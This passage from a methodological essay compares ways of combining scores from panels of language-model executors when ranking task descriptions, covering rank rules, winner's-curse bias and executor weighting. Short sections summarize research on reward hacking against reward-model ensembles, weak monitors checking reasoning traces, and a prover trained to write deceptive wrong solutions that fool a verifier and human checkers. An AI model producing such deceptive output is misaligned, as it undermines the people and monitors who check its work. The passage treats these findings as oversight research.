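A *rank rule* ignores the size of the differences and considers only which description does better on each executor. *Copeland's rule* compares every pair of descriptions, and the one that scores higher on more executors wins. A description's Copeland score is its number of wins minus its number of losses. A beats B by two executors to one, and would still win if its score on the weak executor were zero.

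An evaluator can also set a floor. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) looks for the prompt that does best on a main objective while reaching a required level on all the others. Its objectives are different criteria, but they could also be executors. If every executor has to reach 0.50, only B qualifies, although on 100 inputs its 0.54 is less than one standard error above the floor. When nobody can name a floor, the paper recommends reporting the *Pareto set*, which here would contain every description that no other description matches or beats on all executors. Both A and B belong to it.

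### The same example after correction

The weak executor may score low because it is bad at the task, which the corrected score takes into account.

| | Strong | Middle | Weak | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Gold description | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 | | |
| A, corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B, corrected | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

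B now has the slightly higher mean. The gold description raises the weak executor's accuracy by only 0.30, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for the other two, so dividing by these gains gives more weight to differences on the weak executor. A's leads on the other two become 0.22 and 0.16, and B's lead on the weak executor becomes 0.40.

Neither the raw nor the corrected mean is good evidence that one description is better. If each accuracy comes from 100 inputs with independent errors, the raw means differ by 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.03, and the corrected means differ by 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.09. The separate scores are more useful because they show that A works as well as the gold description for two executors but gives the third less than half of the possible benefit, while B gives all three about 80%.

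The correction also changes which executor gives B its minimum score, from the weak executor (0.54 before correction) to the strong one (0.78 after). Copeland's rule gives the same result as before, because the correction never changes the order of two descriptions on the same executor.

### Rank rules and what they discard

The main argument for ranks is that they don't depend on the scale of the scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied eight voting rules to tables of language systems and test tasks in *Vote'n'Rank*, treating each task as a voter. They point out that an average makes sense only if a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, and they question whether a good result on one task should compensate for a bad result on another. Both objections also apply to averaging across executors, though the corrected score partly meets the first.

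The rules give different winners on the Navigate prompts from the transfer table above. These results use the raw scores:

| Prompt optimized on | Mean | Minimum | Lowest two | Contests won (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.757 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.806 | 0.568 | 0.670 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.762 | 0.464 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0.570 | 3 |
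| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.792 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 4 |

DeepSeek's prompt has the highest mean, but the prompt from Qwen2.5-32B scores higher on four of the five executors. Out of 250 questions, Qwen's prompt leads by 3, 17, 2 and 8 on those four and trails by 47 on the fifth, the model DeepSeek's prompt was tuned for. The mean gives full weight to that 47-question gap. Copeland's rule counts the gap as just one loss, but it also gives a lead of two questions the same weight as a lead of 17, even though a two-question lead could easily be luck.

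One remedy is to count differences within the margin of error as ties worth half a point to each side. *FiRE* (2026), which ranks translation systems from pairwise comparisons, gives half points for ties and divides each system's points by its number of comparisons, so that systems compared different numbers of times can be ranked together. Dividing this way also helps when some runs are missing from a table. *FiRE* calls its method a normalized Copeland rule, but it counts every comparison, not just the overall winner of each pair. If the table is complete, the method ranks the descriptions in the same order as the *Borda count*, in which a description earns a point on each executor for every other description it outscores.

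Under the Borda count, adding new descriptions can reverse the order of A and B even though their own scores stay the same. Suppose the evaluator adds two poor descriptions, C and D, which lose to both A and B on the strong and middle executors but score 0.50 and 0.46 on the weak one, between A and B. A then gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, whereas A led by 2 to 1 before the addition.

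Copeland's rule is less prone to this, but it can still happen. Rofin and colleagues built up a leaderboard of 30 language systems by adding them one at a time in random order. New systems changed the order of the existing ones about 8 times per run under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule. This never happened under the mean, since a system's average doesn't depend on the other systems. Copeland's rule also left 6 of the 30 systems tied, and a rule that counts only first places left 25 tied.

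A description that beats every other one is a *Condorcet winner*, but sometimes there isn't one. If three executors rank three descriptions 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, description 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which chooses prompts through pairwise contests, selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the prompt that wins the most contests. In a three-way cycle, each prompt wins one contest, so they still tie.

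*What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the *Kemeny consensus* instead, the ranking that contradicts the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. In its experiments on language benchmarks, the consensus was more reliable and robust than the mean and led to different conclusions about which systems were best. The case against averaging is weaker for a panel of executors because its scores, unlike those in the benchmarks, are all accuracies on the same inputs.

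### Why a raw minimum misleads

In the Navigate table, all five prompts score lowest on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which hardly does better than guessing on this task. Ranking the prompts by their minimum therefore ignores the other four models. Similarly, every set of fact-completion prompts from Rakotonirina and colleagues scores lowest on either GPT-2 or DistilBERT, the two weakest of the 15 models that ran them.

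| Proposes candidates | Selects among them | Mean over 15 models | Minimum | Model with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | T5 | 29.48% | 10.19% | GPT-2 |
| BERT | GPT-2 | 26.99% | 7.53% | GPT-2 |
| BERT | BERT | 26.87% | 4.70% | GPT-2 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 18.94% | 4.37% | DistilBERT |
| T5 | T5 | 18.88% | 4.71% | DistilBERT |
| T5 | GPT-2 | 15.98% | 3.65% | DistilBERT |

The GPT-2 that proposes and selects is the medium version, and the one with the minimum score is the smallest. The choice of rule hardly matters here because the prompts from BERT and T5 have both the highest mean and the highest minimum, and they beat each of the other sets on at least 12 of the 15 models. The rules are most likely to give different results when the texts are close in quality or help different executors.

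A minimum that comes from one executor also wastes most of the data. With 100 inputs, A's minimum has a standard error of 0.049, the same as the weak executor's score alone. The standard error of A's mean is 0.020, because the mean uses all 300 answers.

When several executors are about equally good, the minimum tends to underestimate their accuracy. Suppose five executors each have a true accuracy of 0.80 with some description. On 100 inputs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04. The lowest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard errors below zero, so the expected minimum is 0.80 − 1.16 × 0.04, or about 0.75. With three executors it would be 0.77 and with ten 0.74, so minimums from panels of different sizes are not comparable.

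Executors that answer the same inputs share part of their luck, which makes the bias smaller. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, simulated panels with errors made of a shared and an individual part. In the notation used here, the error of executor $j$ on description $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\; z_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; u_{ij}\big)$$

where $z_i$ and $u_{ij}$ are independent standard normal variables and $\rho$ is the correlation between two executors' errors. The shared part $z_i$ moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which executor comes last. Only the individual part does, and for five equally good executors

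$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j \varepsilon_{ij}\big] = -1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If half of the sampling variance is shared, the expected minimum rises from 0.753 to 0.767. The shared part still makes the minimum vary more from one set of inputs to another, but it doesn't bias the minimum.

Correcting the scores first stops a weak executor from supplying the minimum just because it is weak, but it can bring back the downward bias. B's raw minimum is almost unbiased because the weak executor scores far below the other two. After correction, B's scores are close together (0.78, 0.84 and 0.80), and the weak executor's score has a standard error of about 0.21 because its divisor is small. In repeated runs with 100 inputs and independent errors, B's corrected minimum would average about 0.68, roughly 0.10 too low. A's would be nearly unbiased because its lowest score, 0.40, is far below its other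 two. B would still usually win here, but the bias generally works against descriptions that serve all executors equally well, which are the ones a minimum is supposed to find.

### Bootstrapping over inputs

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary with other inputs by drawing new samples from the ones already tested. It needs no further calls to the executors:

1. Draw 100 inputs at random from the 100 tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
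2. For each input drawn, take the marks of all executors under all descriptions, including the gold and empty ones.
3. Recalculate every accuracy and corrected score, then the mean, minimum and ranks.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and record the middle 95% of each result, and of the difference between A and B.

The second step preserves the correlation between the executors' errors. Resampling each executor's answers separately would treat those errors as independent and give the wrong margin of error for the mean. It would also lose the advantage of comparing A and B on the same inputs.

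For five equally good executors, a bootstrap correction removes only about 0.02 of the minimum's 0.05 downward bias. The correction adds back the gap between the observed minimum and the average resampled minimum, but this gap is too small because the observed scores are already spread out by chance and the resampling starts from them. A cleaner method is to pick the executor that scores lowest on half of the inputs and report its accuracy on the other half. That result can be slightly too high if the first half pointed to the wrong executor, and it has a larger standard error.

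Resampling inputs doesn't show how the result would change with other executors. Three to five executors are too few to resample in the same way, so the held-out executor test remains the better check.

### The winner looks too good

Choosing the highest score creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose 50 descriptions are equally good and each panel mean has a standard error of 0.032, as calculated earlier for five independent executors with 100 inputs each. The highest of 50 normal errors averages 2.25 standard errors, so the winner appears 0.07 better than it is. With 500 descriptions, this would rise only to about 0.10. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for well-behaved errors with standard error $\sigma$, the expected overstatement among $n$ candidates is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is 0.09 for 50.

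Real descriptions differ in quality, and then the highest score is partly deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. On a fresh set of inputs, the winner's expected overstatement is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_n$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. If the true quality of the 50 descriptions has a standard deviation of 0.05, $h^2$ is 0.71 and the overstatement falls to 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.10 it is 0.02.

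The same study examines loops in which a program revises a text and keeps the revision if it scores better. A revision that is worse by exactly one standard error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain is 1.53 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 0.032, a revision that lowers the true score by 3 points would, in those cases, appear to raise it by almost 2 on average.

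Evaluators usually pick the winner on one set of inputs and report its score on a new set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separate data are needed even though the model never trains on the inputs, because choosing and reporting on the same data biases the score.

For a panel, new inputs correct only part of the overstatement. In the earlier calculation, about 30% of the variance behind the 0.032 came from the choice of inputs and 70% from the executors' peculiar responses to particular descriptions. New inputs would therefore remove about 0.02 of the 0.07 overstatement. The other 0.05 would reappear because the winner happens to suit these five executors. That is a real advantage for someone who will use only those five, but it is an error in a claim about other models, and detecting it requires executors that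 took no part in the selection.

Picking the description with the highest minimum combines the two biases. If 50 descriptions all have a true accuracy of 0.80 on all five executors and the errors are independent, each minimum averages 0.75, and the highest of the 50 minimums is about 0.81. The biases happen to nearly cancel in this case. On new inputs, the chosen description's minimum would fall back to about 0.75.

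### Mean and worst case in published work

*Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) already suggested optimizing one prompt for several models as future work. It tested mathematics prompts on four models they weren't tuned for. The optimized prompts generally beat the original prompt on two of the models named in its results, but the original beat them all on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) trained a speaker model to describe an object so that a listener model could pick it out, using 1, 10, 20 or 30 listeners. As the number of listeners grew, the gap in accuracy between the training listeners and new ones closed. Speakers trained with a single listener also used words further from those of the correct descriptions. This is good evidence for using several models as readers, but the experiment did not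 compare rules for combining their results.

More recent studies mostly report a mean and a count. *MoMHa* (2026) optimized a harness (the instructions and tooling around a model) on Claude Haiku 4.5, then ran it unchanged on 12 models. It averaged 0.434 on a score combining accuracy, safety and token efficiency, compared with 0.384 for the next best method. It was the best method on 8 of the 12 models, so the higher mean didn't come from just one or two of them. Most of the gain came from safety rather than accuracy, which can't be seen from the combined score alone.

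In their prompt-trimming experiment, Alfageeh and colleagues report both a prompt's mean accuracy and the number of other models on which it produced usable output. The prompts trimmed for gemma-2-9b-it and Mistral-Small-24B both worked on all five other models, with mean accuracies of 96.7% and 88.8%, respectively. Without the count, if the mean covered only usable outputs, a prompt that works perfectly on one model would score higher than one that works almost perfectly on five.

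In the chess study, the rule would change which prompt wins. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite would win if each prompt were scored by the gain on its own model. If each were scored by its smallest gain across the other models, Jev's prompt would win, because Lesort and colleagues found that it was the only one to help all of them. That smallest gain was a single puzzle, though, and could be luck.

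The two rules have met directly in research on *reward models*, which are trained to score a model's answers as people would. They are closer to judges than to executors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question, and a larger reward model stood in for human opinion. They compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

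$$\text{mean}_i - \lambda\,\text{variance}_i$$

When the training labels were all correct, each rule improved the final answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate disagreement between people, the improvement reached about 75%. But with the mean, choosing from more answers eventually made the chosen ones worse, which didn't happen with the other two rules. The mean rises if even one reward model overrates an answer, while the minimum rises only if all of them do. Coste and colleagues note that the minimum can be too cautious and lose some quality.

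Afrin and Shihab found much less difference. They used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalized mean for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The test was hard because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32.

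These results probably favor the minimum more than a test with executors would. The five reward models in the first study were near-copies of similar ability, so no weak member dominated the minimum, and the errors it prevented were scores that were too high. Executors can also score too high, by guessing the task, but many of their errors are scores that are too low, because the marking program missed correct answers or the reply ran out of space. The minimum selects these low scores. The penalty has a similar problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, A and B both score 0.73 in the example, but much of what the penalty subtracts reflects differences in the executors' abilities, not faults in the descriptions.

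No published study seems to have chosen task descriptions by the mean and by the minimum over the same executors, then tested both choices on new executors. Repeating the earlier leave-one-out exercise on the Navigate table gives a very small version of this test. On the executor left out, the prompt with the highest mean had an average rank of 4.0 out of five, compared with 3.1 for the prompt with the highest minimum and 2.4 for Copeland's winner, counting ties as average ranks. The minimum and Copeland's rule both limit the advantage that DeepSeek's prompt gets from its own model. Five closely matched prompts on one task are not enough evidence to recommend Copeland's rule, but repeating the calculation on a larger table would be easy and worth doing.

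### Which rule for which purpose

The mean of the corrected scores is the best default for most comparisons of descriptions or inducers. It uses all the data and isn't dominated by executors that are good or bad at the task. The raw mean is better for a company that will run a description on a known mix of models and wants to know how many answers will be right.

The minimum is right when the description has to work for every reader, such as instructions that customers will run on models they choose. It needs corrected scores, executors that passed the screening, and more inputs than the mean does, perhaps 300 or 400 per executor. With five or more executors, the average of the lowest two is less sensitive to one unlucky score. A floor is often closer to what people want than a minimum, since a company may need every model to reach 90% of the gold description's benefit and not care which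 description exceeds that by the most. Rank rules are most useful as a check. If description A has a higher mean than description B but scores lower on four of the five executors, someone should look at the fifth.

The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because anyone who chose it afterwards could make either A or B win.

Publishing the whole table of scores also helps, because readers who need a different rule for combining them can apply it without running anything again. For 50 descriptions and five executors, the table has 250 scores, plus ten for the gold description and the no-description baseline. Chlenski and colleagues give the average change from borrowed prompts and all the results for their eleven models, so a reader who uses two of those models can look up that pair. Pal and colleagues report how often models are right and, separately, how often they agree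 with each other, which cannot be calculated from any combination of accuracies.

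## How much weight to give weak and strong executors

The panel mean weights every executor equally. An evaluator could instead give more weight to strong executors, because when they fail, the description is more likely to be the cause, or to weak ones, because they are less able to make up for what a description leaves out.

### What each kind of executor reveals

Suppose the task is to turn dates such as "March 5, 2021" into "2021-03-05". The scores below are invented.

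| Description | Strong | Weak | Incapable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the date in year-month-day form. | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Write four digits for the year, two for the month and two for the day, with hyphens between them. Put a zero before single-digit months and days. | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The first description doesn't mention leading zeros. The strong executor knows the convention and adds them anyway, so its two scores are almost the same. The weak executor leaves them out and writes "2021-3-5", so it is right only when the month and day both have two digits, which is 18% of the year. Its low score shows that the description is incomplete. The third executor can't convert month names into numbers, so it fails with either description.

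A weak executor can fail because it loses track of a long description, even when the description isn't missing anything. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite may have lost track of the detailed instructions in Chen and colleagues' tests in this way.

The explicit description wins under any weighting here because it scores higher on all three executors. Weights matter when the ranking differs between executors, as it did for descriptions A and B in the previous section. A's corrected scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.40 on the strong, middle and weak executors, and B's were 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80.

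### Four ways to set the weights

A weighted panel score has the form

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\tilde{s}_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j = 1$$

where $\tilde{s}_{ij}$ is the corrected score of description $i$ on executor $j$. Four choices of $w_j$ are worth considering:

- **Equal weights:** $w_j = 1/K$.
- **Accuracy:** $w_j = s_{Gj} / \sum_k s_{Gk}$, where $s_{Gj}$ is executor $j$'s accuracy with the gold description.
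- **Separation:** $w_j = I_j / \sum_k I_k$, where $I_j$ measures how well the executor distinguishes better descriptions from worse ones.
- **Audience:** $w_j = q_j$, the share of intended readers who resemble executor $j$.

Weighting models by accuracy makes more sense for judges than for executors. An accurate judge's verdict is more likely to be right, but the strong executor in the date example would get the most weight even though it barely distinguishes the two descriptions.

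### Weighting by separation

The *two-parameter item response model* comes from educational testing, where it relates a student's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. Here the description takes the student's place and the executor takes the question's:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the chance that executor $j$ gets an input right with description $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the quality of the description. The parameter $b_j$ is the quality at which the executor gets half the inputs right, so a strong executor has a low $b_j$. The slope $a_j$ determines how sharply its accuracy rises as descriptions improve.

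The *information* in one answer is the squared rate at which accuracy changes with quality, divided by the variance of the answer. In this model the rate is $a_j P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$ and the variance is $P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$, which gives

$$I_j = a_j^2\,P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$$

With equal slopes of 1, an executor at 70% accuracy provides 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 units of information per answer, while one at 98% provides 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. An improvement that raises the weaker executor from 70% to 72% would raise the stronger one only from 98% to about 98.2%. The stronger executor's score is less noisy, but not by enough to make up for this smaller change. It would need about 1,070 inputs to provide as much information as the weaker one does with 100. Very weak executors have the same problem, since one at 2% also provides only 0.0196 units per answer.

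It would be a mistake to multiply raw accuracies by these numbers. If $x_{ij}$ is the number of inputs out of $N$ that executor $j$ gets right, the most likely value of $\theta_i$ satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j\,(x_{ij} - N P_{ij}) = 0$$

With equal slopes, the solution depends only on the total number of correct answers, so an unweighted mean of raw accuracies uses all the information. The 98% executor has little influence on that mean because its accuracy hardly changes. The eleven-to-one ratio applies when the evaluator estimates quality from each executor separately and then averages the estimates.

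Corrected scores are estimates of that kind. On their scale, accuracy rises at a rate equal to the gain from the gold description, so the same definition of information gives

$$I_j = \frac{(s_{Gj}-s_{0j})^2}{\bar{s}_j(1-\bar{s}_j)}$$

where $s_{0j}$ is the no-description baseline and $\bar{s}_j$ is the executor's average accuracy with the descriptions under comparison. This formula ignores errors in the gold and baseline accuracies. For A and B it gives the strong, middle and weak executors weights of 0.51, 0.41 and 0.07. The weak executor gets so little because the gold description helps it least and because answers vary most when accuracy is near 50%.

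| Weights | Strong | Middle | Weak | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Separation | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Audience (mostly small models) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

B's score stays the same as the weights change because B works about equally well for all three executors. A's score ranges from 0.58 to 0.96. If the strong and middle executors share the remaining weight equally, A wins only when the weak executor's weight is below 32%. Equal weights give each executor about 33%, so B wins narrowly.

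The separation weights nearly ignore the one executor on which A does badly. That would be reasonable if the disagreement were noise, as the item response model assumes. When every slope is positive, a better description raises every executor's accuracy, so all of them should rank the descriptions in the same order. The model therefore rules out real differences in ranking between executors, which are the main reason for having a panel. It is more useful for finding executors with slopes close to zero so that the evaluator can remove them.

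Audience weights don't have this problem, but setting them requires knowing who the readers are. They also make the result less precise. If the executors' errors are independent and equally large, a weighted mean is as precise as an unweighted mean of $1/\sum_j w_j^2$ executors. With the audience weights above, three executors give only the precision of 1.9.

### Reasoning traces read by weak models

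*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) is the largest study of how useful strong models' writing is to weak ones. It uses 84,396 *reasoning traces*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, from 12 open models. The questions were 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT).

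Two weak models read the traces that had led to correct answers. They were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. Each reader saw a question and the beginning of a trace, continued the reasoning, and gave an answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with beginnings of different lengths, adding three sentences at a time. In simplified form, the usefulness of author $T$'s traces is

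$$U_T = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{f_T^{\text{Phi}}(x) + f_T^{\text{Llama}}(x)}{2}$$

where $f_T(x)$ is the reader's accuracy after seeing the first $x$ percent of a trace and $X$ is the set of percentages. The two readers count equally, even though Phi got more out of the traces. On MATH, both solved about 21% of the problems unaided, but with the traces Phi averaged 53% and Llama 36%.

The two readers nevertheless ranked the 12 authors in much the same order. The rank correlation was 0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on LSAT, or about 0.90 on average. Giving either reader more weight would therefore have changed the ranking only slightly.

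The accuracy of the models that wrote the traces had a correlation of −0.39 with how useful their traces were to these readers. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate writer, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The −0.39 correlation pools 36 combinations of writer and question set, so differences between the question sets may contribute to it. Ranking the 12 writers by their overall averages gives a correlation of only about −0.17. The published 95% interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces and doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of writers.

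Longer traces were more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. Adjusting for length barely changed the correlation between usefulness and accuracy, which became −0.37, but changed the ranking of authors. The adjusted ranking correlated with the original at 0.80 on LSAT but only at 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA.

Some traces also stated the answer before the end. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded every beginning that contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Across all authors and question sets, the new scores still correlated with the old ones at 0.81.

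### Stronger readers and weak monitors

If only weak readers can tell useful traces from less useful ones, stronger readers should produce a different ranking. Roytburg and colleagues tested this on 151 MATH problems. The second column of the table compares each reader's unaided accuracy with the two weak readers' average.

| Reader | Unaided accuracy | Rank correlation with Phi | Range of author scores |
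|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | | | 0.49–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 points | 0.825 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +53.1 points | 0.916 | 0.62–0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | +63.8 points | 0.741 | 0.83–0.98 |

Llama-3.3-70B could solve far more of the problems on its own than Phi could, but it ranked the authors almost the same way. Qwen3-4B, the best unaided solver of the three, gave the authors the most closely spaced scores and agreed least with Phi. The item response model predicts this for a reader near its ceiling, but three readers are too few to establish a pattern.

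Qwen2.5-14B also favoured authors from its own family. The four authors built on Qwen models ranked higher under it than under Phi, by an average of two ranks on MATH, one on GPQA and half a rank on LSAT. This is more direct evidence for leaving the inducer's family off a panel than the agreement between judges described earlier.

In another experiment, Roytburg and colleagues used weak models as judges rather than executors. These *monitors* read a complete trace and decide whether its reasoning is correct. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into correct traces, then checked whether monitors did better on traces from the more useful authors. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are wrong with the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags. The table shows the results for MATH.

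| Monitor | Balanced accuracy (guessing gives 0.5) | Correlation between usefulness and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.865 | +0.845 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.852 | +0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.400 | −0.609 |

The weakest monitor did worse than guessing and reversed the result. Roytburg and colleagues describe the signal on MATH as robust across monitors, which is true of precision (the share of flagged traces that are wrong) but not of F1. With naturally occurring errors, Llama was almost exactly at chance, and its correlation of +0.382 could easily be luck. On GPQA, all three monitors were close to guessing, and no link with usefulness remained after adjusting for length.

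The same small Llama model had ranked the authors sensibly when it only had to continue their reasoning, but it failed as a monitor. An evaluator should therefore screen models on the exact job they will do. Giving an incapable model less weight would still leave some of its misleading results in the average.

### What differs for a task description

A trace works through one problem, so its reader can copy intermediate results or even the answer, whereas an executor has to apply the rule in a task description to new inputs. Executors also see the whole description. The readers in this study mostly saw unfinished traces, which gave an advantage to authors who put the useful steps early. Length should also matter less for descriptions, since most are only a sentence or two.

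The correlation of 0.90 concerns authors, each averaged over many traces. The equivalent for task descriptions is comparing inducers over many tasks, and the result suggests that weights may not matter much in that comparison. It doesn't show that weak and strong executors would agree on which of two particular descriptions is better, because an omission such as the missing zeros can strongly affect the score of one text but barely change an average over hundreds.

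The negative correlation with accuracy suggests that the best problem solver may not be the best inducer. But the 12 authors were solving problems rather than explaining them. An inducer is explicitly asked for a description, so it might be better at including what a weak reader needs.

### The case for strong executors

Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, reporting each one's results and favouring better models. This is good advice if it means excluding models that can't do the job. Beyond that, it conflicts with their main finding, since a more capable model is also more likely to solve the task without using the text.

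Weighting judges by their accuracy has not helped much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, accuracy weighting and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another. Weights can't remove an error that every judge or executor on a panel shares. Judges on other panels share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

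### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already tested, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, whether text that a weak model can check is also easier for people to check. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognize which solutions were correct. They alternately rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and for wrong solutions that it accepted, then trained the verifier on the new solutions.

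Over successive rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at checking the honest solutions. They became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot study. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check.

Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute worked similarly well. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that were hard to read, though often correct. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

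These verifiers were specially trained judges, and the text was a solution to a single problem. The results support using readers that are weaker than the author but still competent. They don't show how much weight to give any particular executor.

### Choosing weights in practice

The evaluator should first remove every executor that fails the screening on the task, because weights are a poor way to deal with incapable models, and then average the corrected scores of the remaining executors with equal weights. Equal weights need no estimated slopes, and no executor can dominate because of a badly estimated weight. If the evaluator knows the mix of models that will run the descriptions, audience weights are a better starting point. To predict the number of correct answers, the evaluator should apply them to raw accuracies.

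Then the evaluator recalculates the ranking with other reasonable weights, which should be listed before the scores are known. These could include weights based on accuracy or on a plausible audience, and weights that leave out or double each executor in turn.

For two descriptions and equal starting weights, one calculation shows whether leaving out any one executor, or doubling its weight, would reverse the order. Let $d_j$ be the first description's lead on executor $j$, negative if it trails, and let $D = \sum_j d_j$ be its total lead, which is positive. The order reverses if we leave out an executor with $d_j > D$ or double the weight of one with $d_j < -D$.

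In the Navigate table, the prompt optimized on DeepSeek-1.5B leads the prompt optimized on Qwen2.5-32B by 17 questions in total. Leaving out DeepSeek-1.5B, where it leads by 47, reverses the order. Doubling the weight of Llama-3.1-8B, where it trails by 17, produces a tie.

With many descriptions, the evaluator can report how many pairs change order under each set of weights, and how many of those pairs had score differences larger than their margin of error. For a close pair such as A and B, reporting the weight at which the winner changes is more informative. A reader can then choose B if they expect more than a third of users to have weak models, or A if they expect hardly any.

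## Whether panel scores agree better with human judgments

A panel's scores can disagree with human judgments even when they depend very little on any single executor. The obvious test is to score some induced task descriptions with a panel and with single executors, then check which scores come closer to human judgments of the same descriptions. Searches of the research literature found no such study. The closest evidence is about model-written reasoning, explanations and answers, and it is mixed.

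### Three human standards

People can judge a task description in three ways. *Correctness* is whether it states the rule that produces the outputs, and someone who knows the rule has to check it. *Clarity* is how easy readers say it is to understand, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Use* is the share of new inputs that people get right when they have only the description. The entries below are guesses for the pluralization task:

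| Description | Correct | Clear to most readers | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plural form of the given word. | Yes | Yes | High |
| Inflect the given lexeme for plural number. | Yes | No | High for linguists, lower for others |
| Add "s" to the end of each word. | No | Yes | High for regular nouns only |

A description can also be correct and clear but hard to use. "Move each letter back 13 places in the alphabet" is easy to understand, but many people will make mistakes when they follow it.

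Execution accuracy resembles use most closely, because both involve a reader carrying out the task. But models and people have different knowledge. Nearly every modern executor can probably interpret "lexeme", so a panel would score the second description about as highly as the first. That score would reflect the second description's correctness but not its lack of clarity. If executors silently repair "Add 's'", the panel would overrate the third description on correctness. It could also overrate that description on use, since people in the experiments by Webson and colleagues faithfully followed misleading instructions.

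Honovich and colleagues checked correctness when they verified their gold descriptions. *ACING* (2024), which presents a method for optimizing instructions on tasks of the same kind, reports ratings from 26 people who judged machine-written instructions for clarity and for semantic alignment, which is close to correctness. Scoring the same instructions with a panel would provide part of the missing comparison, but not the part about use.

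### Reasoning that several models can follow

The study by Pal and colleagues comes closest to linking several model readers with human opinion. The readers were five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, each of which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. As described earlier, shared reasoning raised agreement between the readers from 25% to 66% in this test.

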